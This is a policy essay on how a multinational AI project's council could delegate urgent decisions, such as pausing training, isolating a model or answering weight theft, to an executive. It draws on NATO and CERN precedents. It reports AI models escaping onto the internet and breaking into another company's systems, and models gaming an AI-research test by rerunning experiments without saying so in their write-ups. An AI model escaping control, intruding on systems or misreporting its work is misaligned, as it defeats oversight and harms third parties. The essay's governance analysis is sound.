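# Delegating Urgent Decisions from Member-State Councils to the Executive of an International AI Project

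## Which decisions in an AI crisis could not wait

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some researchers and policy writers think several states should go through that period together, in one multinational project that builds or governs the most advanced systems. International organizations usually divide authority between a council of member-state representatives, which has the final say and meets from time to time, and an executive, such as a director-general, who runs the organization between meetings. This works when important decisions can wait for the next meeting. In a takeoff crisis, they might not be able to wait. If a thief were copying a model, or a model had escaped its operators' control, delay could cause serious harm. The council could prepare by delegating to the executive the power to decide some matters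 in its place.

### A project on paper

No such project exists, and the proposals for one give little detail on who would decide what. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage sketched a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle-physics laboratory. Countries and companies would pool their resources in a single civilian effort, secure its chips and data centers, and only then push toward systems well beyond human intelligence. Brundage notes that this definition leaves open, among other things, how the project would make decisions, big and small. Brundage also thinks the lack of a detailed plan is the main reason the idea has won so little support.

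*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes a European project with a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. It calls for governance that balances "decisiveness and oversight" but does not resolve how to strike that balance. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, goes further. It proposes a US-led project modelled on Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global communications satellite network. Other members would have real influence over a small number of decisions, and the United States would run everything else from day to day, partly to avoid excessive bureaucracy. (Forethought presents the series as work in progress that it does not plan to continue.) The proposal divides decisions by importance, which leaves a gap because a decision important enough for the members may also be too urgent to wait for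 them.

### How fast takeoff might be

The fear that members would have only hours or days owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorted takeoffs by length. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or longer. Governments would have time to build new institutions in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one people would have almost no chance to deliberate, and the outcome would depend on what they had prepared beforehand. If a takeoff lasted only minutes, delegating to a human executive would not help much either, since a director-general who needs an hour to understand the situation would be too slow.

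If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, each generation may arrive sooner than the last. Much of the present dispute is about this feedback loop, and researchers disagree about how strong it already is.

The most striking evidence of fast AI progress comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published a record of how well 13 of the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. All 13 were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the record for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On a logarithmic scale, the models' prediction error, or "loss", fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.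 According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

The jump may have a more mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It may then have applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, using computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up, and it should flatten again.

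Loss also misses a lot of progress. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same pretraining loss, though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came almost entirely from later stages of training. Mowshowitz still reads the new data as a sign that progress is accelerating. But the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that two broader indices of model capabilities, the ECI and the MCI, show no matching break. METR's researchers have so far offered only a hypothesis about why, which is that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The factor of seven therefore describes one ingredient of progress at one company and does not imply that a takeoff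 would be seven times shorter.

The evidence for a slow feedback loop includes a more direct test that the research group Epoch AI ran in October 2026 (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither model's write-up made this clear. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did not fully solve the task either, so having the idea is apparently only part of the difficulty.

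This was a single task, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast", but a separate Epoch test had a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. The six included the two at the top of Epoch's index, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI's loss record reflects the combined effect of people, AI tools and computing power, while Epoch's October test measured what the models could do alone. Progress can speed up a great deal before AI can do the research without people. The evidence does not support a takeoff of hours or days starting from the systems of late 2026. The largest training runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites, so with present methods a single new generation takes longer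 than Bostrom's entire fast takeoff. A takeoff of a year or two is much harder to rule out.

### Two clocks

Even in a takeoff lasting a year, the council may have only an hour to make a particular decision. The time available for a decision runs from when someone learns of an event to when a response would no longer help. Similarly, a ship on a voyage of several months can have only minutes to avoid a collision.

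Events of this kind already unfold over days. By OpenAI's own account, models under test got out onto the internet from 8 July 2026 and broke into another company's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July, began containment on 20 July and stopped training the main model involved on 25 July. It had no member states to consult, and containment began about one day after the alert. If a council had needed a week to convene first, containment would have begun about eight days after the alert. Delegation can prevent that kind of delay, but it could not have shortened the eleven days before the alert.

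The length of the takeoff still matters, mostly because it affects whether a council can correct an emergency decision afterward. A council that spends six months reviewing what its executive did would still have time to correct it in a ten-year takeoff, but in a one-year takeoff the review would use up half the time, and by then it may be too late to change the outcome.

### Five decisions and their deadlines

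Brundage names theft and rogue rivals among the dangers a joint project would face, but gives no deadlines for responding to them. The deadlines in the table are therefore illustrative guesses based on how the systems work, and a different data center or model could change them considerably.

| Decision | Illustrative deadline | Can the council undo it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | Hours to a day | Yes, at the cost of lost time |
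| Isolate a model that is acting against its operators | Minutes to an hour | Mostly, unless essential services depend on the model |
| Respond to theft of model weights | Minutes to hours during the copying, days afterwards | Cutting connections: yes. Accusing or attacking the thief: no |
| Respond to a rival's breakout or attack | Minutes to hours for an attack, days to weeks for a breakout | Defensive steps: yes. Retaliation: no |
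| Start the next stage of development | Weeks to months | Only in part |

**Pausing a training run.** Mid-run tests might reveal a dangerous ability, or signs that the model is deceiving its testers, and further training could strengthen either one. Developers save copies of the model during training and can resume from the latest one, so a pause loses very little work. If a run takes three to four months, a one-day pause adds about 1% to its length and a one-week pause adds 6 to 8%. The harm from wrongly continuing could far exceed the loss of expensive chip time from an unnecessary pause.

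**Isolating a model.** This means cutting the model's network access and revoking its credentials. It is the decision with the shortest deadline, because a model that has obtained passwords can open new routes out while people confer. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that has not become law, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials, order a company to shut down an AI system. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stand in the meantime, apparently so that a dangerous system would not keep running for the week an appeal might take.

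The bill also gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is reasonable for a written record but too slow for an emergency warning. An executive with a one-hour deadline would need a direct line to the people who monitor the systems.

A company ordered to shut down a model would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it could later switch the model back on. The decision is harder when hospitals or power grids depend on the model, because a sudden shutdown could itself do lasting damage. The bill directs the Secretary to consider that risk when writing the rules, and to consider milder measures such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or going back to an earlier version.

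**Responding to theft.** Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model without the project's safeguards. Brundage counts the theft of a system that "requires extreme care to operate" among the worst cases. If the weights fill one terabyte and the thief has a connection of one gigabit per second, copying them takes a little over two hours. Somebody has to cut the connection within that time, and it is easy to restore later.

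Once the stolen copy is complete, the project cannot undo the theft and must decide how to respond. It might warn governments, help them prepare their defenses, publicly accuse a state, or try to sabotage the copy. Most of this can wait a few days. An accusation or an act of sabotage commits every member state in its foreign relations and cannot be fully undone.

**Responding to a rival.** A breakout is a sudden advance by a developer outside the project, perhaps in breach of an agreement. It matters because much of the case for a joint project rests on its lead. Brundage argues that a project far ahead of all others can take its time on safety, and a rival that closes the gap takes that time away. But evidence of a breakout, such as unusual chip purchases, a jump in electricity use or a surprising result, would probably accumulate slowly and be open to argument, so a council could meet several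 times before the evidence was clear.

A cyberattack on the project's own data centers may leave only minutes to disconnect machines or move work to a backup site, and the project can reverse those steps the next day. Retaliation, by contrast, may start a conflict, and in the first hours the project may well have misidentified the attacker.

One decision is whether to start the project's next stage, which might be a larger training run or letting the current model take over more of the research. Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common limits on capability. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has doubts about using loss as the measure but shares the aim of avoiding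 AI that improves itself without human oversight. Under a rule like Pachocki's, the decision has no deadline, and the project moves ahead when the evidence is good enough.

Rivals can still create a deadline for deciding whether to start a training run. A project with a three-month lead would lose it by spending four months on the decision. But ministers would still have weeks to read a report and argue about it. Starting too early is also harder to correct than waiting too long. The project can stop the run and delete the model, but its staff will remember the methods, and a thief may already have a copy. If the project waits too long, it loses some of its lead, but the council can still vote to start.

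## How long a consensus council takes to decide

NATO offers the best evidence on how quickly such a council decides, because its members have had to make several decisions within days and some of the people involved later wrote accounts of them. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest decision-making body, has 32 members, each with an ambassador at its headquarters in Brussels. According to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*, the ambassadors meet at least once a week, act on instructions from their capitals and never vote. They decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member objects.

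A council for an AI project would probably be slower than NATO's, at least at first. The delegates to a body like CERN's council live in their own countries and receive formal notice of meetings, whereas NATO's ambassadors can gather the same evening. NATO's times are therefore closer to the best case for a large council than to the average.

### From a warning to a decision

In February 2003 the members argued over whether to prepare for an Iraqi attack on Türkiye. The case went through every stage of the procedure, including those that uncontroversial proposals skip.

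As the United States prepared for war with Iraq, it suggested that NATO's military staff plan Türkiye's defense. *NATO Decisionmaking*, by Leo Michel, who had been the Pentagon's director for NATO policy until the year before, dates the first such suggestion to late January. Belgium, France, Germany and, at first, Luxembourg resisted because the United Nations was still debating whether to authorize the war, and they thought planning for its consequences would look like accepting it.

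The military staff could not begin on their own, because SACEUR, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who commands NATO's operations, needs the Council's permission for formal planning as well as for action. Under the process NATO has since set out, the Council makes five decisions, and any member can block each of them. The Council orders an assessment, chooses a response and tells the commander to plan it, approves an outline, approves a full plan, and authorizes its execution.

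The Council discussed a draft on 6 February. By then the Americans had dropped two of their requests and kept only the defensive ones, according to RFE/RL (2003), a US government-funded broadcaster. Sixteen of the 19 members were in favor. Secretary General George Robertson sent every member the proposals by letter under a silence procedure, which meant they would take effect automatically unless a member objected by Monday, 10 February.

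NATO uses silence procedures because an ambassador often cannot state a government's position in the meeting. The ambassador has to send the text home, where the foreign ministry may need to consult the defense ministry or the whole cabinet. The deadline gives governments time to answer but limits how long they can take. A member that objects must do so in writing, and the proposal then normally goes back to a committee. In a later memo for Sweden's defense research agency, FOI (2024), Michel adds that most of the deciding happens in committees and in talks between governments, before a text reaches the Council.

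On the morning of the deadline, France, Germany and Belgium objected. Türkiye then invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which lets any member that feels threatened call for consultations. In the afternoon the chairman of NATO's Military Committee briefed the ambassadors on the threat from Iraq. Ideally, members would share an understanding of the threat before the draft, but here the order made little difference. Robertson had already said that all 19 governments agreed on their duty to defend Türkiye and on the substance of the plans, but they disagreed about when to start.

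NATO's *Consultations on measures to protect Turkey* (2003) gives the length of two of the Council meetings that followed: 20 minutes on the evening of 11 February and 45 minutes on the evening of the 12th. Most of the delay was therefore private talks and waiting for three governments to change their instructions, and very little of it was formal debate.

The members broke the deadlock by moving Türkiye's request to the Defence Planning Committee, which also worked by consensus but had 18 members. France had no seat there because it had left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. Germany then dropped its objection. Belgium, now the only objector, held out through 13 hours of talks on 16 February, RFE/RL reported, until the text recognized the primacy of the United Nations in dealing with Iraq. The committee then told the military to plan.

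The request took ten days to go from draft to approval. The silence procedure took four of those days, including a weekend, and the objection took the other six. The military needed three more days to turn the request into plans, and on 19 February the committee authorized the measures themselves. Even then Türkiye had no new defenses, and an official had told RFE/RL that Patriot air-defense missiles would take up to a month to arrive.

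Other decisions are delayed inside member governments, largely out of view of NATO's staff. Benecke (2007), in *Reconsidering NATO's Decision Making Process*, notes that Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands and Türkiye need their parliaments' approval before sending troops, and that NATO has little influence over such national procedures. Benecke, a German colonel, also writes that governments are reluctant to share intelligence because they fear exposing their sources. The ambassadors may then be judging the same proposal on different evidence. A council facing a suspected theft of model weights could easily have this problem, since one member's intelligence service might hold the best evidence.

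### Consent without a yes

When silence counts as consent, a government can let a decision through without voting for it. Michel thinks this matters a great deal and uses Greece as the example. In 1999, as NATO prepared to bomb Yugoslavia over Kosovo, polls showed that about 95% of Greeks were opposed. The Greek government did not object, but it kept its own forces out of the combat. Michel argues that if the ambassadors had been required to raise their hands to vote, Greece might have had to vote no, and one or two other reluctant members might have followed.

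The silence procedure also protects governments from publicity. NATO does not announce who has objected, although the names often leak, and governments have no formal abstention to explain at home. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (2004), the procedure works best when there is a single doubter, who must write a letter of opposition and stand alone. In 2003 there were three doubters, so none had to object alone.

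The drawback is that a member that merely lets a decision pass has not promised to help carry it out, and Greece did not help. This would matter less for an order to pause a training run, which the project's own staff can carry out, than for a response to theft that requires every member to close its networks to the thief.

The Secretary General chairs the Council, proposes texts and sets the deadlines for silence, but cannot overrule a member. NATO's members are sovereign states, and none has given an official in Brussels the power to send its soldiers to war against its will. After the 2003 dispute, when some senators wanted to abolish the consensus rule, Secretary of State Colin Powell replied that no member, "including the United States", would let others decide its defense commitments. The Secretary General also has a tactical reason for restraint, because Michel observes that when an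 official tries to push past one member's objection, others tend to object in sympathy, knowing they may be the next to need the same protection.

### Two faster decisions

On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, NATO's staff had almost no policy on terrorism and no guidance from any capital. Buckley (2006), who was assistant secretary general for defense planning and operations at the time, recalls a discussion that evening about whether an airliner counts as a weapon. Buckley and two colleagues then drafted a statement invoking Article 5, under which an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. They looked for phrases that the members had accepted in 1999, since governments find it easier to agree to words they have agreed to before. Nobody yet knew who had directed the attacks, so the draft said that Article 5 would apply if the attack proved to have come from abroad. NATO's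 *Statement by the North Atlantic Council* (2001) kept that condition.

Robertson received the draft at about 7:30 the next morning and had it sent to Washington, which approved it before the Council met. Almost all the ambassadors were ready to agree. A few first wanted confirmation that each member would judge for itself what help was necessary, and that NATO would take no collective action without another Council decision. Robertson adjourned the meeting, the legal adviser wrote a reassuring memo, and the Council approved the text with no significant change.

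NATO usually gives the time for this decision as 24 hours. But Robertson (2011), in *Being NATO's Secretary General on 9/11*, recalls getting the final answer at 9:20 pm on 12 September. The first plane had struck at 2:46 pm Brussels time the day before, so the decision took about 30 and a half hours. The 19 capitals spent five and a half of those hours considering the text, while Robertson telephoned prime ministers and, through one foreign minister's mobile phone, an entire cabinet. (Benecke's figure of six hours for the whole decision probably comes from this last stretch.)

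The members could agree so quickly partly because the agreement committed them to little. It remained conditional until 2 October, when an American official briefed the Council on the investigation and the members accepted that the attack had come from abroad (NATO 2001). Two days later they approved eight practical measures that the United States had requested, including closer intelligence sharing (Robertson 2001, *Statement to the Press*) and radar aircraft to help patrol American airspace. Most of the 23 days between the attacks and this approval went to finding out who was responsible and what the United States wanted from its allies, so they are a poor measure of how fast the Council decides.

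The Council decided even faster on 24 February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. RTÉ's *'We knew'* (2023) reports that Jens Stoltenberg, by then Secretary General, learned of the invasion at about 4 am, while the memoir that RFE/RL reviewed gives the time as 4:25. The Council met in emergency session and decided to activate the alliance's defense plans, as NATO (2022) confirmed the same day. NATO last updated its photo page of the press briefing after the meeting at 13:46, so the decision took less than ten hours.

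The decision also followed eight years of preparation. NATO had drawn up the plans after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and it had warned of the invasion for months. Agence Europe's *Stoltenberg convenes virtual summit on Friday 25 February on Russian invasion* reports that SACEUR asked for the activation, so the ambassadors were deciding that morning on a specific request to use existing plans.

| Trigger | Decision | Time taken | Execution |
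|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the United States, 11 September 2001 | Article 5 invoked conditionally, 12 September | About 30 hours | None until the members took further decisions |
| The same attacks | Eight practical measures, 4 October 2001 | 23 days, or 2 from the finding that the attack came from abroad | Radar aircraft and other help followed |
| Draft on planning Türkiye's defense, 6 February 2003 | Planning approved, 16 February | 10 days, or 6 from Türkiye's own request | Measures authorized on 19 February; up to a month for Patriots to arrive |
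| Invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | Defense plans activated the same day | Under 10 hours | Forces began to deploy afterward |

Three crises are a small sample, and people remember them because they were unusual. NATO makes thousands of decisions a year, and many are slow because nobody is in a hurry. The Congressional Research Service reports that a working group on the deployment to Bosnia in the 1990s met for eight months before its document reached the Military Committee.

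Still, the fast cases give a rough minimum for how long a council takes to decide, and that is too long for the most urgent decisions in an AI crisis. Under the illustrative deadlines given earlier, an executive would have minutes to an hour to isolate a model, and about two hours to interrupt the theft of a one-terabyte file. Even the Council of February 2022, with plans ready and months of warning, would have missed both deadlines by hours. It could have met the one-day deadline for pausing a training run, and could easily have met the deadline for accusing a state of theft.

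The comparison with NATO is misleading because the two kinds of decision take different amounts of time to carry out. If missiles take a month to arrive, ten days of debate add about a third to the total response time. Engineers can cut a data center's network connection in seconds, so the council's debate would account for nearly all of the delay.

### Waiting for the last reply

Some of the delay comes from the number of members. Suppose a council must hear from every government, and each replies independently after an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 6 hours. Then 63% of replies arrive within 6 hours, but a few take a day or more, and a government that has been silent for a day should still need another 6 hours on average.

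While *k* governments have yet to reply, the next reply therefore arrives after 6/*k* hours on average. These waits add up to an average of 6 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*n*) hours before the last of *n* replies arrives. If each government also has a 2% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Members | Average wait for all replies | Average wait for a bare majority | Chance of at least one objection |
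|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 hours | 9 hours | 4% |
| 9 | 17 hours | 4.5 hours | 17% |
| 32 | 24 hours | 4.4 hours | 48% |

*All figures are illustrative.*

With 32 members, the last three replies account for 11 hours of the 24-hour wait, including 6 for the last reply alone. A council that needs only a majority doesn't wait for these replies, and its waiting time hardly changes as it grows from 9 members to 32. Under consensus, the same growth adds 7 hours to the wait and nearly triples the chance of an objection, and the added objections do more harm than the slower replies.

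The 6-hour mean reply time is an assumption, and capitals can answer much faster in a real emergency. In September 2001, 19 capitals took five and a half hours, which under the model implies a mean reply time of about an hour and a half. With that mean, 32 capitals would need a little over six hours.

Under a silence procedure, the council no longer has to wait for replies, so a decision with a 12-hour deadline takes 12 hours whether there are 2 members or 32. But the procedure doesn't lower the risk of an objection, which grows with each extra member and each extra approval. If a 32-member council took five decisions in sequence, and each member had a 2% chance of objecting to each one, all five would pass without an objection only about 4% of the time.

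The weakest assumption here is that governments reply independently. They talk to each other, read the same intelligence and watch what the largest members do, so they tend to hurry or hesitate together. The last reply therefore usually comes sooner after the others than the formula suggests, and the average wait for the full set is shorter than 24 hours. But one government with an unusually slow procedure can make the wait longer than estimated. If a member must wait three days for its parliament, the council must wait three days too, however quickly the other 31 reply.

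Objections also cluster on particular proposals. Suppose 24 proposals in 25 draw no objections, and each member has a 50% chance of objecting to the other one. Each member still objects to 2% of proposals on average, but a council of 32 now meets an objection only 4% of the time instead of 48%. This is closer to how NATO works, since it could hardly get through thousands of decisions a year if half of them failed. But the rare proposal that splits the members may be the one that matters most. Objections cluster in a chain of five approvals as well. A government that accepted the first will probably accept the rest, and one that strongly opposed the first will have four more chances to stop the process.

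### Politics or procedure

People who have worked at NATO tend to blame its delays on politics. Buckley, who drafted the Article 5 statement, and Kurt Volker, a former US ambassador to NATO, write in *NATO Reform and Decision-Making* that the trouble in 2003 came from a breakdown in the strategic consensus between Europe and America, not from the decision-making process. If they are right, an AI project with a consensus council should worry less about its rules than about whether its members want the same thing.

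The comparison between 2001 and 2003 supports them. The same 19 governments, with the same Secretary General and the same consensus rule, took about 30 hours in 2001 and ten days in 2003, so the rule cannot explain the difference. The members were authorizing military plans in 2003 and a conditional statement in 2001, but Robertson's account of 2003 leaves little doubt that they were arguing about the coming war and hardly at all about the plans.

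The claim is weak because a different rule would have produced a faster decision in 2003, even with the same political disagreement. Sixteen of 19 members were in favor on 6 February, so a majority vote would have settled the matter that day. Michel himself considered a "threatened ally" rule, under which a member's request for defense planning would pass unless all the other members agreed to refuse it. He wrote that under this rule the Council would have approved Türkiye's request quickly and might have avoided a public stalemate.

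The change of committee adds some evidence, because the members reached agreement within a day of taking their seats without France, but the date of the deal weakens that evidence. RFE/RL (2003) had reported on 11 February that France and Belgium would hold out until the UN's chief weapons inspectors addressed the Security Council on the 14th. The deal came two days after that date, so Belgium may have softened its position partly because the event it was waiting for had passed.

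Three governments objected for political reasons, but they could block the other sixteen only because the Council decided by consensus. The insiders are right that quicker paperwork would not have saved Türkiye much time, but a different decision rule would have made a difference. Politics also does not explain the ten to thirty hours that the Council needed when everyone agreed. Most of that time went on drafting, consulting capitals and getting people into a room, and goodwill could not reduce it to the hour in which an AI project might have to isolate a model.

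In 2020 the NATO Reflection Group, a panel of experts appointed by the Secretary General, recommended finding ways to reach consensus within 24 hours in a crisis and measuring the time to a decision in every exercise. It noted that single members were blocking decisions more often, and suggested that only ministers, and no longer ambassadors, should be able to block them. The panel still called consensus the only appropriate basis for decisions that may send people into combat.

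Defenders of the consensus rule would add that delay is sometimes its purpose. The NATO Defense College's *New Research Division Publication* (2016) summarizes a report's argument that consensus, though it causes delays, keeps members from stumbling into "unwise and later untenable political fiascos". France, Germany and Belgium could have made the same argument about preparing for a war they opposed. The argument is good when waiting does little harm, as is usually the case when a council is deciding whether to start a larger training run, but it has little force when a thief is copying the weights.

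NATO would also find it hard to move away from consensus now. It dissolved the Defence Planning Committee in 2010, after France had rejoined the military structures, so it can no longer route a decision through that committee as it did in 2003. Any change to the consensus rule would need consensus, and Michel doubts that the United States would accept a voting system in which it could lose. The founders of an AI project would face a milder version of this problem. Each could refuse to sign a treaty it disliked, but they would be choosing the voting rule before anyone knew which member it would overrule.

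## What CERN's Director-General may decide alone

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote in the council. A simple majority of those present and voting decides any matter for which the convention sets no higher threshold, whereas in NATO's council any member can block any decision.

Between Council meetings, CERN's Director-General runs large, expensive and sometimes dangerous machines. The Director-General has twice made contested or urgent decisions about them with little or no help from the Council. The Council has handled one political crisis itself.

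### Who holds which power

The Council sets policy, approves the programmes of activities and adopts the budget. A programme might be building and operating a particular accelerator, and the Council must vote again to change its definition. The Director-General is CERN's chief executive officer and legal representative, and attends Council meetings without a vote. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government, and the members promise not to try to influence them. In an AI project, this rule would matter most when the executive had to shut off a model that a powerful member was using.

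The Convention doesn't define what a chief executive officer may do, and it has no clause on emergencies. Favre's slides from CERN's legal service, *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN*, describe the Director-General's job as managing the organization, drafting proposals for the Council in every field and carrying out the Council's decisions. The Director-General is also the Council's secretary, so the delegates rely on the official they supervise for much of their information.

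| Decision | Who decides | Votes needed with 23 members |
|---|---|---|
| Running, stopping and repairing machines within an approved programme | Director-General | None |
| Any matter with no special rule | Simple majority of members voting | 12 if all vote, 7 if only 12 do |
| Budget | Two-thirds of members voting | 16 if all vote, 8 if only 12 do |
| Approving or changing a programme | Two-thirds of all members | 16 |
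| Appointing or dismissing the Director-General | Two-thirds of all members | 16 |
| Delegating further authority to the Director-General | Two-thirds of all members | 16 |
| Admitting a member or amending the Convention | All members | 23 |

CERN had 23 members when it voted on Russia, and 12 of them made a quorum. When the Council counts only the votes cast, it ignores abstentions, but when it needs two-thirds of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Dismissing a Director-General requires two-thirds of all members, so eight members can prevent it by voting no, abstaining or not attending.

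Article VI lets the Council delegate to the Director-General authority to act for CERN "in other matters". The clause excludes no subject and sets no time limit, so in principle the Council could use it to grant emergency powers. The Convention's examples of delegated authority are much more modest: hiring and dismissing staff, and accepting gifts. The clause also sets no majority for taking back a delegated power. That may not matter much for gifts, but founders of an AI project would want to settle it before copying the wording.

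CERN's Council needs consensus only when it chooses to require it. Under the rules of procedure adopted in June 2023, it may do so to secure strong political support for a major decision (CERN, 2023). The examples in the rules all concern countries that want to join or become associates. CERN's *Our Governance* says that in practice the Council aims to get as close to unanimity as it can. The majority can still act without unanimity, so a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise.

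### How soon the Council can meet

CERN tries to set the dates of its ordinary sessions two years ahead, and delegates receive at least 21 days' notice and an agenda. The President of the Council, or any five members, can call an extraordinary session with ten days' notice. In cases of extreme urgency, the President alone can waive the ten-day requirement. The Council normally meets in person, but the President can move a meeting online in exceptional circumstances after talking to the Director-General.

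These provisions suggest that the Council could meet within a day or so if its President thought it necessary, but the rules on documents make that less certain. Delegates should normally have the papers 14 days before a session. If a decision cannot wait for the next session, they must still have the papers seven days before, and the Council can shorten that period only if no member objects. Decisions on matters of substance also need a written proposal unless every member agrees to do without one.

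One government could therefore insist on a week's delay, even though it could not defeat the proposal. The rule gives ministries time to read a budget. After a suspected theft of model weights, however, it would give a single reluctant member, for seven days, the same power to delay that France, Germany and Belgium had at NATO in 2003. An AI project that adopted majority voting to gain speed would need to check its rules of procedure, as well as its treaty, for such vetoes.

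### Closing a collider against its users' wishes

LEP, the Large Electron–Positron collider, ran for eleven years in a 27-kilometre tunnel under the Swiss-French border. CERN planned to close it in 2000 and put a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in the same tunnel. That summer one of LEP's detectors recorded a few collisions that looked like traces of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had sought for decades. CERN postponed the shutdown from the end of September to 2 November so the experiments could collect more data.

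On 3 November the physicists presented their results. Physics World's *CERN split over collider closure* (2000) reports that the combined signal had risen from about 2.2 to 2.8 standard deviations, short of the 5 that physicists require to announce a discovery. LEP's supporters wanted to run it for another year. But excavation for the LHC was about to reach LEP's tunnel, and a delay meant stopping the work and paying penalties to the contractors. Luciano Maiani, then Director-General, and Roger Cashmore, then director of research, later put the total cost at about 120 million Swiss francs (*Higgs10*, 2022).

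Maiani consulted three advisory bodies, and according to Physics World none of them could agree on an answer. He seems to have made up his mind by 4 November, when he wrote to the chair of one of them about the prospect of another inconclusive year: "I am not going to go this way." On 8 November he announced that LEP had shut down for good. Technical staff learned of it from the press release. The staff association, which represented more than 70% of CERN's employees, accused him of deciding "on the sly".

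The physicists who wanted to revive LEP put their hopes in a committee of the member states, which met on 17 November but could not reach a consensus either. Its statement, quoted in CERN Courier's *The final curtain falls on LEP* (2001), supported the Director-General "in the absence of a consensus to change the existing programme", which was to close LEP in 2000. Maiani and Cashmore later wrote that the Council "wisely accepted our advice", which makes the members sound more united than they were.

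Maiani won because the approved plan already called for closing LEP. Its supporters needed the members to agree on a change, so the committee's failure to agree left the closure in place. If the approved programme had kept LEP running through 2001, the same divided committee would have given him no support for closing it early. The case is good evidence that a Director-General can carry out an approved plan against strong internal opposition, but much weaker evidence that one can depart from a plan.

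Maiani also shut LEP down before taking the irreversible step of dismantling it. Engineers could have switched it on again in the nine days before the members' committee met. CERN's *LEP shuts down after eleven years of forefront research* (2000) said that the full Council would confirm the start of dismantling in December. The Council's confirmation was a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because CERN (2000) described LEP as already "being dismantled" when the Council met on 15 December.

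In 2012 the LHC experiments found the Higgs boson at a mass of about 125 GeV, well above the 115 GeV that LEP's data had suggested. Maiani was right not to bet on the signal, but he could not have known that in November 2000, when one of the advisory committees put the chance of finding evidence strong enough to claim a discovery by the end of the following year at 50:50.

### Repairing one without a vote

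On 18 September 2008 the Council congratulated CERN's staff on the first beam in the LHC (CERN, *Hundred and Forty-Eighth Session of Council*, 2008). Around noon the next day, an electrical connection between two magnets failed during a test. The power supply tripped and a switch began to drain the current, both automatically. Within a second, an arc had punctured the vessel that held the magnets' liquid helium. The escaping gas tore some magnets from their anchors in the concrete floor, but nobody was hurt. CERN (2008) published this sequence of events four weeks later.

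No human executive could have acted in that second. Engineers had decided years earlier what the protective systems should do, and the systems worked as designed but could not prevent the damage. An AI project would face a similar problem if a model began copying itself to outside machines. An automatic cutoff could respond in seconds, and the executive's first decision would come after the cutoff had worked or failed.

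The Council next met 83 days after the accident. By then CERN had found the cause, identified spare magnets, and decided not to run high currents through the machine again until it had added new warning systems and better pressure relief. On 5 December, six days before the session, CERN (2008) announced that the LHC would restart the following summer and that 53 magnet units had to come out of the tunnel for cleaning or repair. The record of CERN's *Hundred and Forty-Ninth Session of Council* (2008) shows that the delegates "took note" of presentations on the status and cost of the repairs, but it lists no vote on them.

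The management could act so freely partly because CERN could afford the repairs. Swissinfo's *Big bill for Big Bang machine repair job* reports an estimate of more than 35 million francs, about a third of one percent of the machine's cost. A CERN spokesman said the laboratory would pay from its existing budget and would not ask the members for more. If the repairs had cost ten times as much, the Director-General might well have needed a new budget, and the members could have attached conditions to it.

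The management was also free to make a judgment about safety. In February 2009 it confirmed, under a new Director-General, Rolf Heuer, a restart schedule six weeks later than the previous one. CERN Courier's *LHC consolidation work proceeds apace* (2009) explains that engineers had designed the new pressure-relief system in two phases. Calculations showed that the first phase would keep the damage minor if the same accident happened again. Only the second phase, with extra valves on all the main bending magnets, would keep damage minor in every worst case. The management chose to fit the extra valves in four of the LHC's eight sectors before the restart and in the other four in 2010. It also held the beams to a lower energy during the first run and had outside experts review the new electrical protection.

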